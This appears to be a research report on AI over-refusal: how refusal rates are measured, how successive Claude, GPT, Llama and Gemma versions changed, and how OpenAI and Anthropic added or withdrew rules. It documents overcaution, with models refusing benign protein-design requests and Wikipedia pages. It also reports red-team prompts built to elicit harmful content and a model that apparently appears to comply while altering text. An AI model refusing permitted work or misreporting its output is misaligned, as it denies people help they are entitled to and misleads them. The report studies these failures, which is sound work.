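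Results might differ for harmless prompts and larger models, but Jordan found some inconsistency there too. Jordan took harmless prompts that current models had refused once and asked each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts got both refusals and answers. Under a looser rule for cases where the judges disagreed, the range was 21.8% to 34.5%.

This inconsistency affects overall rates much less, because new refusals and new answers can cancel out. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate on *OR-Bench*'s hard set stayed between 95.5% and 96.7% at five temperatures. A single try per prompt may be enough to measure an overall rate, but claims about one prompt or a small difference between two models need repeated tries.

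Researchers also have to keep the prompts separate from one another. *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) examined the opposite error, in which a model answers a request that it should question or decline. Its 400 prompts were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. In the original analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused a run of ambiguous prompts, a "refusal cascade" that none of the other three models showed.

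The original test ran the prompts in one continuous conversation. When Gupta repeated it with a separate session for each prompt and three tries, the cascade turned out to be an artifact of the original set-up. Within a conversation, a model processes its earlier answers along with each new question, so one refusal can make the next more likely. A researcher who counts these refusals as independent results may mistake one event for dozens. Testing in separate sessions solves this problem, but it can't detect refusals that build up when real users ask several questions in a row.

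### The bare model and the full product

Researchers can test an open model alone, but with a commercial model they usually test a service that may include safety classifiers. On *OR-Bench*'s hard set, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of the prompts, the lowest rate among the six models Jordan tested. Anthropic's classifiers blocked another 17.4%, bringing the total to 23.6%, the third highest rate.

Researchers studying the effect of refusal training need the 6.2% figure, but users of the service encounter the full 23.6%. Researchers who read only the model's written answers will miss most of the over-refusal, and those who report only the total may attribute refusals caused by a classifier to the model's training.

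A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The model could score differently before and after that change even with identical weights. Test results therefore need a date. *BioTIER* retested four leading commercial models in July 2026 to see whether their refusals were stable.

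### Why fixed tests lose value

XSTest can no longer separate leading models. Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each refused just one of its 250 harmless questions, and *ORFuzz* had already found that three open models refused none of them. A model that refuses 1.2% of such questions still has about a one-in-twenty chance of refusing none of 250, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out some over-refusal.

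Models may score better on over-refusal tests because they have become better at reading context, or because developers trained them on the published questions or close copies. In the second case, the improvement may not extend to other requests. Either cause can produce the same score, so researchers need new prompts to tell them apart.

Fixed tests also miss subjects that their creators did not think of. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, report that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even unjust or absurd ones. Whether those refusals count as over-refusal depends on the developer's policy, but a near-perfect XSTest score does not reveal them.

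Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, built OverBench to keep up with changing models. For each model, they record which of 30,000 existing prompts it refuses and train a small classifier to predict its refusals. They estimate how much each word contributes to a predicted refusal, then divide that figure by the word's frequency in English to pick out telling words such as "sneak" rather than common ones.

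GPT-4o-mini then writes new harmless prompts around the three highest-scoring words. If the classifier predicts that the model will refuse a new prompt, the prompt joins the set and becomes a starting point for more. No word can serve as a trigger more than 50 times, which keeps the set varied. Finally, the model under test answers the prompts, so the reported refusal rate doesn't depend on the classifier's predictions. Repeating this process for 25 models produced 450,000 prompts, including a hard set of 30,000 that at least five models had refused.

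This method finds new weaknesses, but it makes comparisons over time harder. If each new model is tested on prompts written for it, a higher refusal rate may mean only that the search for prompts worked better. Comparing generations requires giving every model the same pooled prompts, and that pool will become outdated like any other fixed set. Pu and colleagues also did not measure justified refusals, so a model could do well on OverBench by answering everything.

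### Counting requests and counting sessions

A refusal rate can refer to requests or to sessions, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a filter blocks 0.25% of requests, each independently of the others. The share of 20-request sessions with at least one block is:

1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.049

The same filter therefore blocks one request in 400 and affects about one session in 20. If each session had 100 requests, about 22% of sessions would contain a block.

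Blocks probably cluster, because someone working on computer security asks many similar questions and may rephrase one after a block. A thousand sessions of 20 requests contain 20,000 requests, and the filter blocks 50 of them. Those 50 blocks affect 5% of sessions if each falls in a different session, but only 1% if every affected session has five. Converting between the share of requests blocked and the share of sessions affected therefore requires knowing how long sessions are and how much the blocks cluster.

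### What a benchmark cannot show

A benchmark measures how often a model refuses a certain kind of prompt, but not how often people send such prompts. Suppose a model refuses 20% of a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming. If one in 1,000 real requests resembles them, these refusals affect 0.02% of all requests. If one in 20 does, they affect 1%.

Researchers can come closer to answering this by using logs of real conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of three open models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Beam refused least on this broader sample, although it had complied less often with harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The sample probably still contains some harmful prompts, so these figures are not over-refusal rates.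 WildChat's users may also ask for different things than, say, the customers of a coding service.

Benchmarks also can't measure how a refusal affects the user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated one such effect from the logs of 15 mostly older models. The study looked at nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and checked whether the user sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and conversation log with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The estimates cover justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, and they don't show whether users who left found help elsewhere. Kireyev concludes that the effect depends on who uses a model, so a developer has to measure it among its own users.

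## What happens when successive models take the same tests

Several teams have given the same requests to older models and their successors, with conflicting results. On a biology test, refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled between two versions of Claude Opus, but in most other comparisons refusals fell or held steady. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the teams asked and whether they tested the models with a filter in front.

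### Four versions of Claude Opus on a biology test

The sharpest rise appears in *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 study that gave 19 models 141 prompts about computational protein design, the use of software to design new proteins, for example as drugs. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and within each set the task stays the same while the protein changes. One set asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, a protein from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin controlled by the US government in the "dual-use" version. The researchers sorted the proteins into these tiers by fixed rules, using public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms.

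Every model received each prompt five times, along with a short system prompt describing it as a helpful computational biology research assistant. Three AI models from other companies graded the answers by majority vote, counting both outright refusals and answers that steered away from the task as refusals.

The table shows the share of attempts that each version of Opus refused. The row for Opus 4.8 comes from the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which includes a later test on 29 May. Youden's J is the dual-use rate minus the benign rate.

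| Version | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% | 0.43 |

Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Their results differed in six of 703 matched attempts: 4.6 refused three that 4.5 had answered and answered three that 4.5 had refused. Between 4.6 and 4.7, the results differed in 113 attempts, and in 112 of those the newer version refused where the older one had answered. If a prompt counts as refused when the model refuses it in most of its five attempts, 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. Of those 23, 21 were benign, nearly half of the 47 benign prompts in the test.

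Chance is a poor explanation for this. If each of the 23 prompts had been equally likely to move in either direction, independently of the others, the probability of all of them moving towards refusal would be about one in eight million. The prompts share templates and probably move together, which weakens the evidence, but it is still strong for this narrow field.

Refusal rates varied widely by type of task. Together, the four Anthropic models tested refused 10.1% of benign attempts that asked for a protein structure prediction and 83.6% of those that asked for an enzyme design. All of these prompts concerned human proteins, so the name of a dangerous organism can't have caused the refusals. Most of the new refusals in version 4.7 were also in design tasks, including eight prompts about binding molecules and five about entirely new proteins.

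Other companies' models show that a model need not refuse such requests. Thirteen of the 19 refused 6% or fewer of the benign attempts, though most of these also refused few dual-use attempts. xAI's Grok 4.20 separated the tiers best, refusing 3.0% of benign attempts and 81.7% of dual-use attempts, for a J of 0.79. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused more than 90% of both and had a J of 0.04.

### What the biology test could not detect

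J fell between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 only because the false positive rate rose. The true positive rate was already 100% for version 4.5. As a check, the team also wrote 15 plainly harmful prompts, and every Opus version tested in the main study refused all of them in all five attempts.

*RefusalBench* calls the change "a calibration regression, not a safety improvement". The results support the claim of a regression for legitimate users on these prompts, but they can't rule out an improvement in safety. Anthropic may have wanted to stop harmful requests that people disguise as innocent ones or split into small steps, but the test includes no such prompts. To measure a safety gain, researchers would need harmful requests that Opus 4.6 answered.

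How many of the dual-use refusals were correct is also debatable. Those prompts describe legitimate research, and some of it could be protective. A molecule that binds to a toxin, for example, might work as an antidote or as part of a detector. The team recognised this difference, because it excluded any defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose from the 15 harmful prompts. If Anthropic's policy allows some of the dual-use requests, the 100% "true positive" rate includes over-refusals.

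For Opus, J is the same whichever set of prompts represents harmful requests, because the models refused everything in both. For some other models, the choice changes the conclusion. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of dual-use attempts but 96.0% of attempts at the plainly harmful prompts. Its J is 0.13 with the dual-use prompts, which would seem to show that it can barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but 0.92 with the plainly harmful prompts, which is nearly perfect.

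The benign label also has a weakness, because the team assigned it according to the protein, without consulting Anthropic's policy. Anthropic may have blocked some of these requests on purpose as a safety margin. It acknowledged doing something similar with its later model Fable 5, whose safeguards it "deliberately tuned" to be cautious, knowing that they would sometimes block benign requests. A deliberate block hinders a researcher as much as an accidental one, but it calls for a different remedy. The developer would have to accept more risk or detect it more precisely.

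All five researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, Inc. They report flat refusals on tasks that their field considers routine, and they point out that one refusal can halt an automated protein-design process. The company may therefore benefit if developers loosen their restrictions on biology, which is a reason to look closely at what the team labelled benign. But the team settled on its main prompts and statistical tests before running any model. It also published those prompts, its code and its results, so anyone who disagrees with a label can change it and recalculate.

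### Whether the model or a filter refused

Most of the Opus refusals probably came from a safety classifier, not the model. On the 15 harmful prompts, every refusal by an Anthropic model was a notice that a filter had blocked the content. The team later tested 36 of its main prompts under four other system-prompt conditions, and the overwhelming majority of refusals from Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 were again filter notices.

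In the same experiment, one system prompt told the models to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents, and to refuse when in doubt. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 86.7% of attempts under this instruction and none under the other three conditions. Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% under all four. Its refusal rate had almost no room to rise, but it also did not fall when the system prompt described the user as a qualified researcher. A filter that judges requests without regard to the system prompt would produce these results.

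Telling Sonnet 4.6 in the system prompt that the user was a qualified researcher raised its refusal rate on benign prompts from 41.7% to 61.7%. This result fits the filter explanation less well. Either the filter also checks the system prompt, or the model made some of these refusals itself.

*RefusalBench* also argues, on weak evidence, that Anthropic's models use a few standard refusal messages. Of their 2,223 refusals in the main test, 99.8% have the same reason label, "safety policy", but the team automatically gave that label to any response that a filter had blocked. If a filter made most of the refusals, they would have the same label whatever the filter's reasons were.

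The team tested versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in the same month, so the results compare three products as Anthropic offered them in May 2026 and don't show how Opus 4.5 behaved when it was new. A stricter filter across the whole service would have affected the older versions too, yet versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused only a third of the benign attempts. Version 4.7 must therefore have had a stricter filter than its predecessors, responded differently to the same filter, or been more inclined to refuse on its own. The study doesn't show whether Anthropic added a restriction or made an existing one more sensitive.

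With Opus 4.8, refusals of benign prompts fell from 77% to 57%, reversing part of the rise. Two of the three grading models had changed by then, which makes the comparison less exact. But blocked responses never reach the graders, so the change matters little if a filter still made most of the refusals. A partial reversal so soon after the rise is consistent with an adjustable filter, although training could also have produced it. Over these four versions, the refusal rate for benign prompts held steady, more than doubled and then fell by about a quarter, ending well above where it started.

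### Fewer flat refusals in most model families

Tests outside biology mostly show the opposite. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 prompts to four models that accept both text and images, and later gave the same prompts to those models' successors. Twenty-six professional testers had written the prompts, half of which included an image, to trick models into helping with crime, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Human raters scored how harmful each response was from one to five and marked "default refusals", meaning generic replies such as "I can't help with that".

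The table gives default refusals as a share of all ratings, calculated from the study's counts. The last column shows how often the prompts drew out at least mildly harmful content.

| Older and newer model | Default refusals | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62% → 55% |
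| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 31.1% → 40.0% | 39% → 34% |

The testers designed every prompt to obtain something harmful, so these rates don't measure over-refusal. They do show that models in three of the four families became less ready to refuse in general. GPT-5 almost stopped giving flat refusals, which should not have happened if each new batch of refusal training made a model more inclined to refuse everything.

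Raters judged 73.0% of GPT-5's responses harmless without marking them as default refusals, compared with 17.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 seems to have given harmless replies in many cases where GPT-4o flatly refused, but some of those replies may still have left out what the user wanted. A count of default refusals misses such replies, so it can exaggerate how much more helpful a model has become.

Some of the former refusals also became harmful answers, though mostly mild ones. The share of GPT ratings at "moderately harmful" or worse fell from 15.2% to 12.7%, so mildly harmful answers account for the whole rise in successful attacks. For Claude, that share rose from 5.7% to 8.2%, so its fall in refusals came with a real loss of safety on these prompts.

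Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm scores to Claude having the highest default refusal rates in both rounds, but in their own counts GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused far more often than the Claude model in the same round. Different people rated each round, 17 in the first and 12 in the second, and they may have applied the label differently. That could explain a small change such as Pixtral's, but hardly a fall from 62.8% to 0.4%.

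Refusals of ordinary questions were already rare and became rarer. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to several models in nine languages and counted only explicit refusals that gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or about 16 refusals and two refusals in 3,600 answers each. About 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were to questions in Swahili and Zulu. Neither model refused any question in English, so a test in English alone would have found no change.

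Trends differed among earlier OpenAI models. Each version of GPT-3.5-turbo tested refused fewer *OR-Bench* prompts than the one before. In the conversation logs that Kireyev studied, GPT-4's refusals of the riskiest tenth of prompts rose and then fell partway back over three releases between March 2023 and January 2024.

A fall in refusals is not always an improvement. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to numerically score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about the "genetic integrity" of human groups. Two models refused at some point, on the grounds that a score would lend the claim scientific credibility, but neither refused to score the control statements. These refusals faded in both model families within one version cycle. The paper describes them as the most defensible responses in the study, so by that judgment the newer versions got worse.

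That study also found that the same model could respond differently depending on how it was accessed. One version refused in all fifteen runs, but through the API it gave the claim 25 every time. Researchers who test an old version in a chat window and a new one through the API could mistake such a difference for a change between generations.

### Opposite results for the same Llama models

Two studies of open models compared Llama-2-7B with its successor Llama-3.1-8B and reached opposite conclusions. Al Hasan and Biswas used ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people. Over-refusal rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. In Alibaba's Qwen family, over-refusal remained low from version 1.5 to 2.5.

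Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, found instead that refusals fell steeply across successive Llama models. They told each model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black person, a Muslim or a transgender woman, and then gave it one of three tasks. Refusals were most common when the model had to rate how offensive a text was. On that task, Llama-2-7B refused 76.5% of the time, Llama-3-8B 23.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 6.1%.

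The tests differ enough for both results to be right. The ToxiGen figures reflect how a model responds to statements about sensitive groups. The persona test measures whether a model will take on an identity and make judgments in that role, which it may refuse to do for reasons unrelated to safety. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues searched for opening phrases such as "as an AI", so they also counted disclaimers about having no personal opinions as refusals. If Meta had trained its later models to omit these disclaimers, the refusal rate would have dropped sharply even if the models handled sensitive subjects the same way as before.

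Refusal rates in the persona study's other model families moved in different directions. Among Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, refusals on the offensiveness task fell from 17.3% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5. In Google's Gemma family, they rose from 0.2% for the original 7B model to 13.2% for the next generation's 9B model.

The rise in Gemma's refusal rate depended almost entirely on the personas. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave the newer model the same task without a persona, it refused about 0.03% of the time. A developer that tested only plain requests would have found no problem, while customers who built characters or simulated survey respondents could have had one request in eight refused. All of these open models are old and much smaller than today's leading ones, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current products. But the results show that a new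 generation can improve on one kind of harmless request and get worse on another.

### Changes between and within versions

Repeated monitoring can detect changes that a single comparison misses. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system called AI Watchman. Every two weeks, it asks models to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages and records which requests they refuse. The pages cover 421 topics, including gun policy, religion and abortion. Wikipedia's text is public and its licence permits copying, so most refusals have little justification.

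From July to September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from refusals in which page length was a stated reason. These made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the refusal rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%.

Leaving out every refusal attributed to length may go too far, because a model's stated reason can be wrong. GPT-4.1 called a page about the persecution of Uyghurs in China too long to repeat, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. If the subject caused some of these "length" refusals, then GPT-5's rate of refusals over content did fall, by between almost nothing and 2.7 percentage points, depending on how many the subject caused. GPT-5 also sometimes appeared to comply while changing or omitting text, and the rates do not include those cases.

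Dai and colleagues also found that refusal rates changed under the same model name. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. The increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which GPT-5 refused, citing their medical detail.

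OpenAI had not announced any change of policy on abortion. The researchers mention a Texas bill on abortion medication that was in the news that week, but they have no evidence that the bill influenced the company.

With so few pages per subject, such jumps could be chance, so the team repeated some of the GPT-4.1 requests 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. This suggests that a single attempt every two weeks can miss even frequent refusals. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but the exact percentages from the regular rounds are not very reliable.

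Because of these changes, users who asked about abortion could truthfully report that GPT-5 had become more restrictive, even though its overall refusal rate across the 421 topics was lower than the older model's.

### Developers' own figures

Developers report much lower rates in their system cards. For several models, Anthropic has published the share of harmless requests that the model refuses when there is no earlier conversation. The table gives the figures for three models from 2025, followed by the wording of the cards' summaries for models from 2026.

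| Model, in order of release | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "very low rates of over-refusal" |
| Claude Opus 5 | "among the lowest" of any recent model |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | "rarely over-refused benign requests" |

The three percentages show no steady trend. They equal 13, 5 and 23 refusals per 10,000 harmless requests. Opus 4.5 refused more than four times as often as Sonnet 4.5, but the increase was fewer than two refusals per thousand requests.

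Developers also change their tests between releases, so reading such a table as a trend is risky. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 introduces a new set of conversations about elections and an updated test of influence campaigns. A harder set of harmless requests could raise the reported refusal rate even if the model had improved. The statement that Opus 5's rate was among the lowest of recent models is useful because it compares models, but it does not give the size of the difference.

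Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, so the result may not describe what people experience with its companion, Fable 5.1, which has its own safeguards for general release. The same summary reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Its low over-refusal rate therefore doesn't establish that it was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

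According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI reported fewer explicit refusals in its system card for GPT-5, a result that agrees with their own count.

### How one model can score both 0.23% and 32.9%

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, while *RefusalBench* found that it refused 32.9% of benign attempts in protein design. Opus 4.7's refusal rate of 76.6% is even further from the rates in Anthropic's cards. These results can all be correct, because a low overall refusal rate on a test that covers many subjects can hide a very high rate in one of them.

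Suppose a developer's test contains 100,000 harmless requests, and 100 of them concern protein design. The model refuses 33 of those 100 and 50 of the other 99,900. Its overall rate is:

(33 + 50) / 100,000 = 0.083%

The next version refuses 77 of the protein requests and the same 50 others:

(77 + 50) / 100,000 = 0.127%

Refusals in protein design have more than doubled, but the overall rate is still close to one in a thousand. The developer could easily attribute the increase of 0.044 percentage points to random variation or a small change to the test.

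The topics of Anthropic's tests make this explanation plausible. The Opus 5 card describes its general safety tests as covering the usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. It deals with biological and chemical weapons separately, and the protections it lists include classifiers that check conversations in real time. A sensitive biology classifier can block a large share of a protein designer's work while hardly affecting the results of a test with few biology requests.

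Some developers' tests may also leave out the classifiers that users encounter, which would lower the reported rate further. Jordan logged classifier blocks separately from the models' own refusals, and a developer could do the same. But according to the Opus 5 card, its evaluations include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, so missing classifiers may not explain the whole gap.

A developer's test may also include many requests that are easier than those in an outside benchmark. The tests can be run at different times too. Anthropic published its figure for Opus 4.5 in 2025, but the biology test took place in May 2026, and the company could have changed the filter in front of the model by then.

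An overall refusal rate averages over whatever mix of requests the developer chose, so it is a poor guide for someone who works mostly in one restricted subject. To detect a rise like the one between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, a developer would have to report results for each sensitive subject separately, test the old and new versions on the same prompts, and leave the classifiers on.

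## The public record of rules added, changed and withdrawn

To check whether a developer keeps adding rules or fails to remove old ones, outsiders need dated versions of its rules. Repeated tests can show that a newer model refuses more, but not how the rules changed. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish some of their rules. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) dates the first draft of the Model Spec to 8 May 2024, and the company has revised the document several times since. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps in an archive that goes back to July 2024.

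In the versions compared below, both developers removed rules, but the rules they removed were almost never ones that made a model refuse.

### The Model Spec from September 2025 to October 2026

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarize four revisions of the Model Spec, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes a fifth. The table lists every principle, section or subject that these summaries describe as new or removed. It omits clarifications, rewordings and changes in a rule's rank.

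| Revision | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Agents act only within an agreed scope; agents limit and disclose side effects; "No other objectives" | None named |
| 27 October 2025 | Signs of delusions and mania; "Respect real-world ties" | None named |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | None named |
| 18 August 2026 | "Be clear about capabilities and limits" | Outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning |
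| 29 October 2026 | "Consider context carefully"; supporting human agency; following social norms | Most detailed style guidance |
| Total | 10 | 2 |

Additions outnumber removals by five to one, but this ratio is rough because the style guidance counts as one removal although it contained many rules, and the principles for teenagers count as one addition although they cover several subjects. The content of the rules matters more than the ratio. Some additions restrict what the model will help with. With a teenager, for example, it should refuse to take part in sexualized or violent role-play or to help conceal harm. Judging by the summaries, neither removal lifted a requirement to refuse.

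OpenAI also loosened rules without deleting them. The rule on side effects requires a model acting for a user, for instance by changing files, to prefer steps that the user can undo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text before and after the October 2026 revision and found that OpenAI had moved this rule from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. According to a Claude model that Mowshowitz consulted, this changed little in practice, given what users could already do. The red-line principles, OpenAI's most basic commitments, did not change.

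OpenAI had loosened the document more openly in an earlier revision, from February 2025, which added the idea that people should be able to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". A count that began with that revision would look less one-sided.

### Anthropic's system prompts

Anthropic's system prompts change more often than the Model Spec. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists the changes made in April 2026. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) and *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compare the prompts before and after the 1 September change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Breunig used a leaked copy, which includes search instructions that Anthropic does not publish.

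Across the two steps, these comparisons name six new or wider limits on what Claude will help with:

| Step | New or wider limits on help |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | A much longer child safety section; no precise diet or exercise figures for users who show signs of disordered eating; permission to decline one-word answers on contested issues |
| Fable 5 to 5.1 | No reproduction of lyrics, poems or book passages; no drawing of known characters or artworks; no telling people that self-harm helps |

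Anthropic also rewrote its rule on illegal drugs, and the new version permits some things and forbids others. The comparisons do not show Anthropic dropping any limit on help.

Over the same two steps, Anthropic deleted or relaxed seven other instructions. Three were about style: a ban on describing actions between asterisks, a ban on certain words and a strict limit on bullet points. The others were a reminder that Donald Trump was president, a set number of searches for each type of question, a procedure for ending abusive conversations and some rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude.

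This count depends on what Willison and Breunig chose to mention, so it may miss a small deletion. However, Willison also had an OpenAI model summarize the Fable changes and told it to look for rules that Anthropic had dropped or loosened. The only ones it listed were the rules about dependence and abusive conversations.

Anthropic readily deleted rules about style and facts. This fits fear of blame better than the idea that staff forgot they could remove things, which would make deletions of every kind rare. Anthropic may also have still needed all its safety rules. The two steps span less than five months, too short a time for many restrictions to become outdated.

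A developer can easily remove a rule when a mistake would do little harm, as Anthropic did with its ban on certain words. In the Opus 4.6 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It dropped the ban for Opus 4.7, presumably because the new model no longer overused those words. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a Russian edition that keeps the prompt in English, shows that the ban returned for Opus 4.8 with "actually" in place of "straightforward". The ban was missing from Fable 5's prompt and came back in Fable 5.1's. A developer could also test a safety rule by deleting it and restoring it if needed, but might learn of the mistake only after someone had been harmed.

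Anthropic also copied rules from one model's prompt to the next. All three limits from the Opus 4.7 prompt were still in the Opus 4.8 prompt six weeks later. Anthropic reused at least some of the text when it moved to a new family of models, too. The paragraph about dependence in the Opus 4.8 prompt of 28 May is identical to the one Breunig quotes from the prompt for Fable 5, a model released on 9 June.

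Under two of the new rules, a refusal affects the rest of the conversation. Once Claude has refused a request for child safety reasons, it must treat everything that follows with "extreme caution". Once it has declined to reproduce a song, it must also decline narrower or reworded versions of the request. If the first refusal was a mistake, the user can't easily correct it by explaining.

### Three restrictions and their origins

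In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI was already changing how ChatGPT handled distress. It began sending sensitive parts of conversations to its slower reasoning models, and on 3 October it updated its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to recognize distress and point people to crisis services.

On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people who had no mental health problems, and announced that it would relax them in most cases. But less than two weeks later, OpenAI made its written rules stricter. It extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a root-level section that discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. The principles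 for teenagers followed in December.

The later summaries of the Spec don't list any mental health rule that OpenAI withdrew. If the company did relax its restrictions, it did so through training, conversation routing or edits too small for the summaries to include. In March 2026, OpenAI released an update meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats in ChatGPT's answers, but it didn't connect the update to mental health. The tightening is therefore much easier to trace than any relaxation.

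In the second case, Anthropic tested Fable 5 before releasing it in June 2026 and found that it responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that updates to the system prompt "largely dealt with" this problem and with weaknesses in child safety.

Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.8 already had detailed rules on suicide and self-harm. Under these rules, Claude should not suggest holding ice cubes or snapping rubber bands as a substitute for self-harm. When it helps a suicidal person make their surroundings safer, it should not name any method of suicide, even to explain what to remove. This may avoid prompting dangerous thoughts, but it also prevents Claude from listing things to lock away when someone asks.

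Three months after Fable 5's release, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt that Claude must not tell people self-harm works or helps, even if they say so themselves. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains its models to behave this way and that the prompt reinforces the behavior. This can't be confirmed from the prompts, but the new line suggests that training alone was not enough.

At the same time, Anthropic deleted the rules against thanking users for reaching out or encouraging them to keep talking. OpenAI had added a rule with a similar purpose less than a year earlier. Breunig suggests Anthropic's rules may have made Claude end conversations too abruptly or reduced use of the product.

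The fix also didn't reach everyone who used the model, because it was in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build on Claude. Those companies' users got the same model without the new instructions, unless the companies wrote their own.

In the third case, the Fable 5.1 prompt, with its long section on copyright, appeared within days after news broke that the music publishers Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over song lyrics in its training data. Willison infers from the timing that the two are connected.

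The rule covers a single chorus and even lines that a person pastes in and describes as their own song, so Claude could turn away a songwriter who wants help with a verse. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are allowed, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date and decline if unsure. In one example in the prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognizes the video game character Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the request and got the axolotl.

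Because Claude is following Anthropic's policy, the parent's experience does not count as over-refusal.

### From refusals to partial answers

OpenAI changed how its models refuse as well as what they refuse. Older refusal training taught a model to either answer a request or decline it. This works poorly for dual-use subjects, where a student and an attacker may ask the same question and the danger depends on how detailed the answer is.

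OpenAI introduced a method called safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025, which assesses the model's answer instead of the user's request. Training rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. If a user asks about a toxin, the model can explain how it affects the body and leave out how to make it.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse in the older way, and ran controlled experiments on the training method. It reported that safe completion made models more helpful and safer, especially on dual-use requests, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

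Ford and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 gives some independent support. GPT-5 gave far fewer flat refusals and more mildly harmful answers, but fewer that were moderately harmful or worse. This is roughly what safe completion should produce, since it replaces refusals with cautious answers. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of safe completion.

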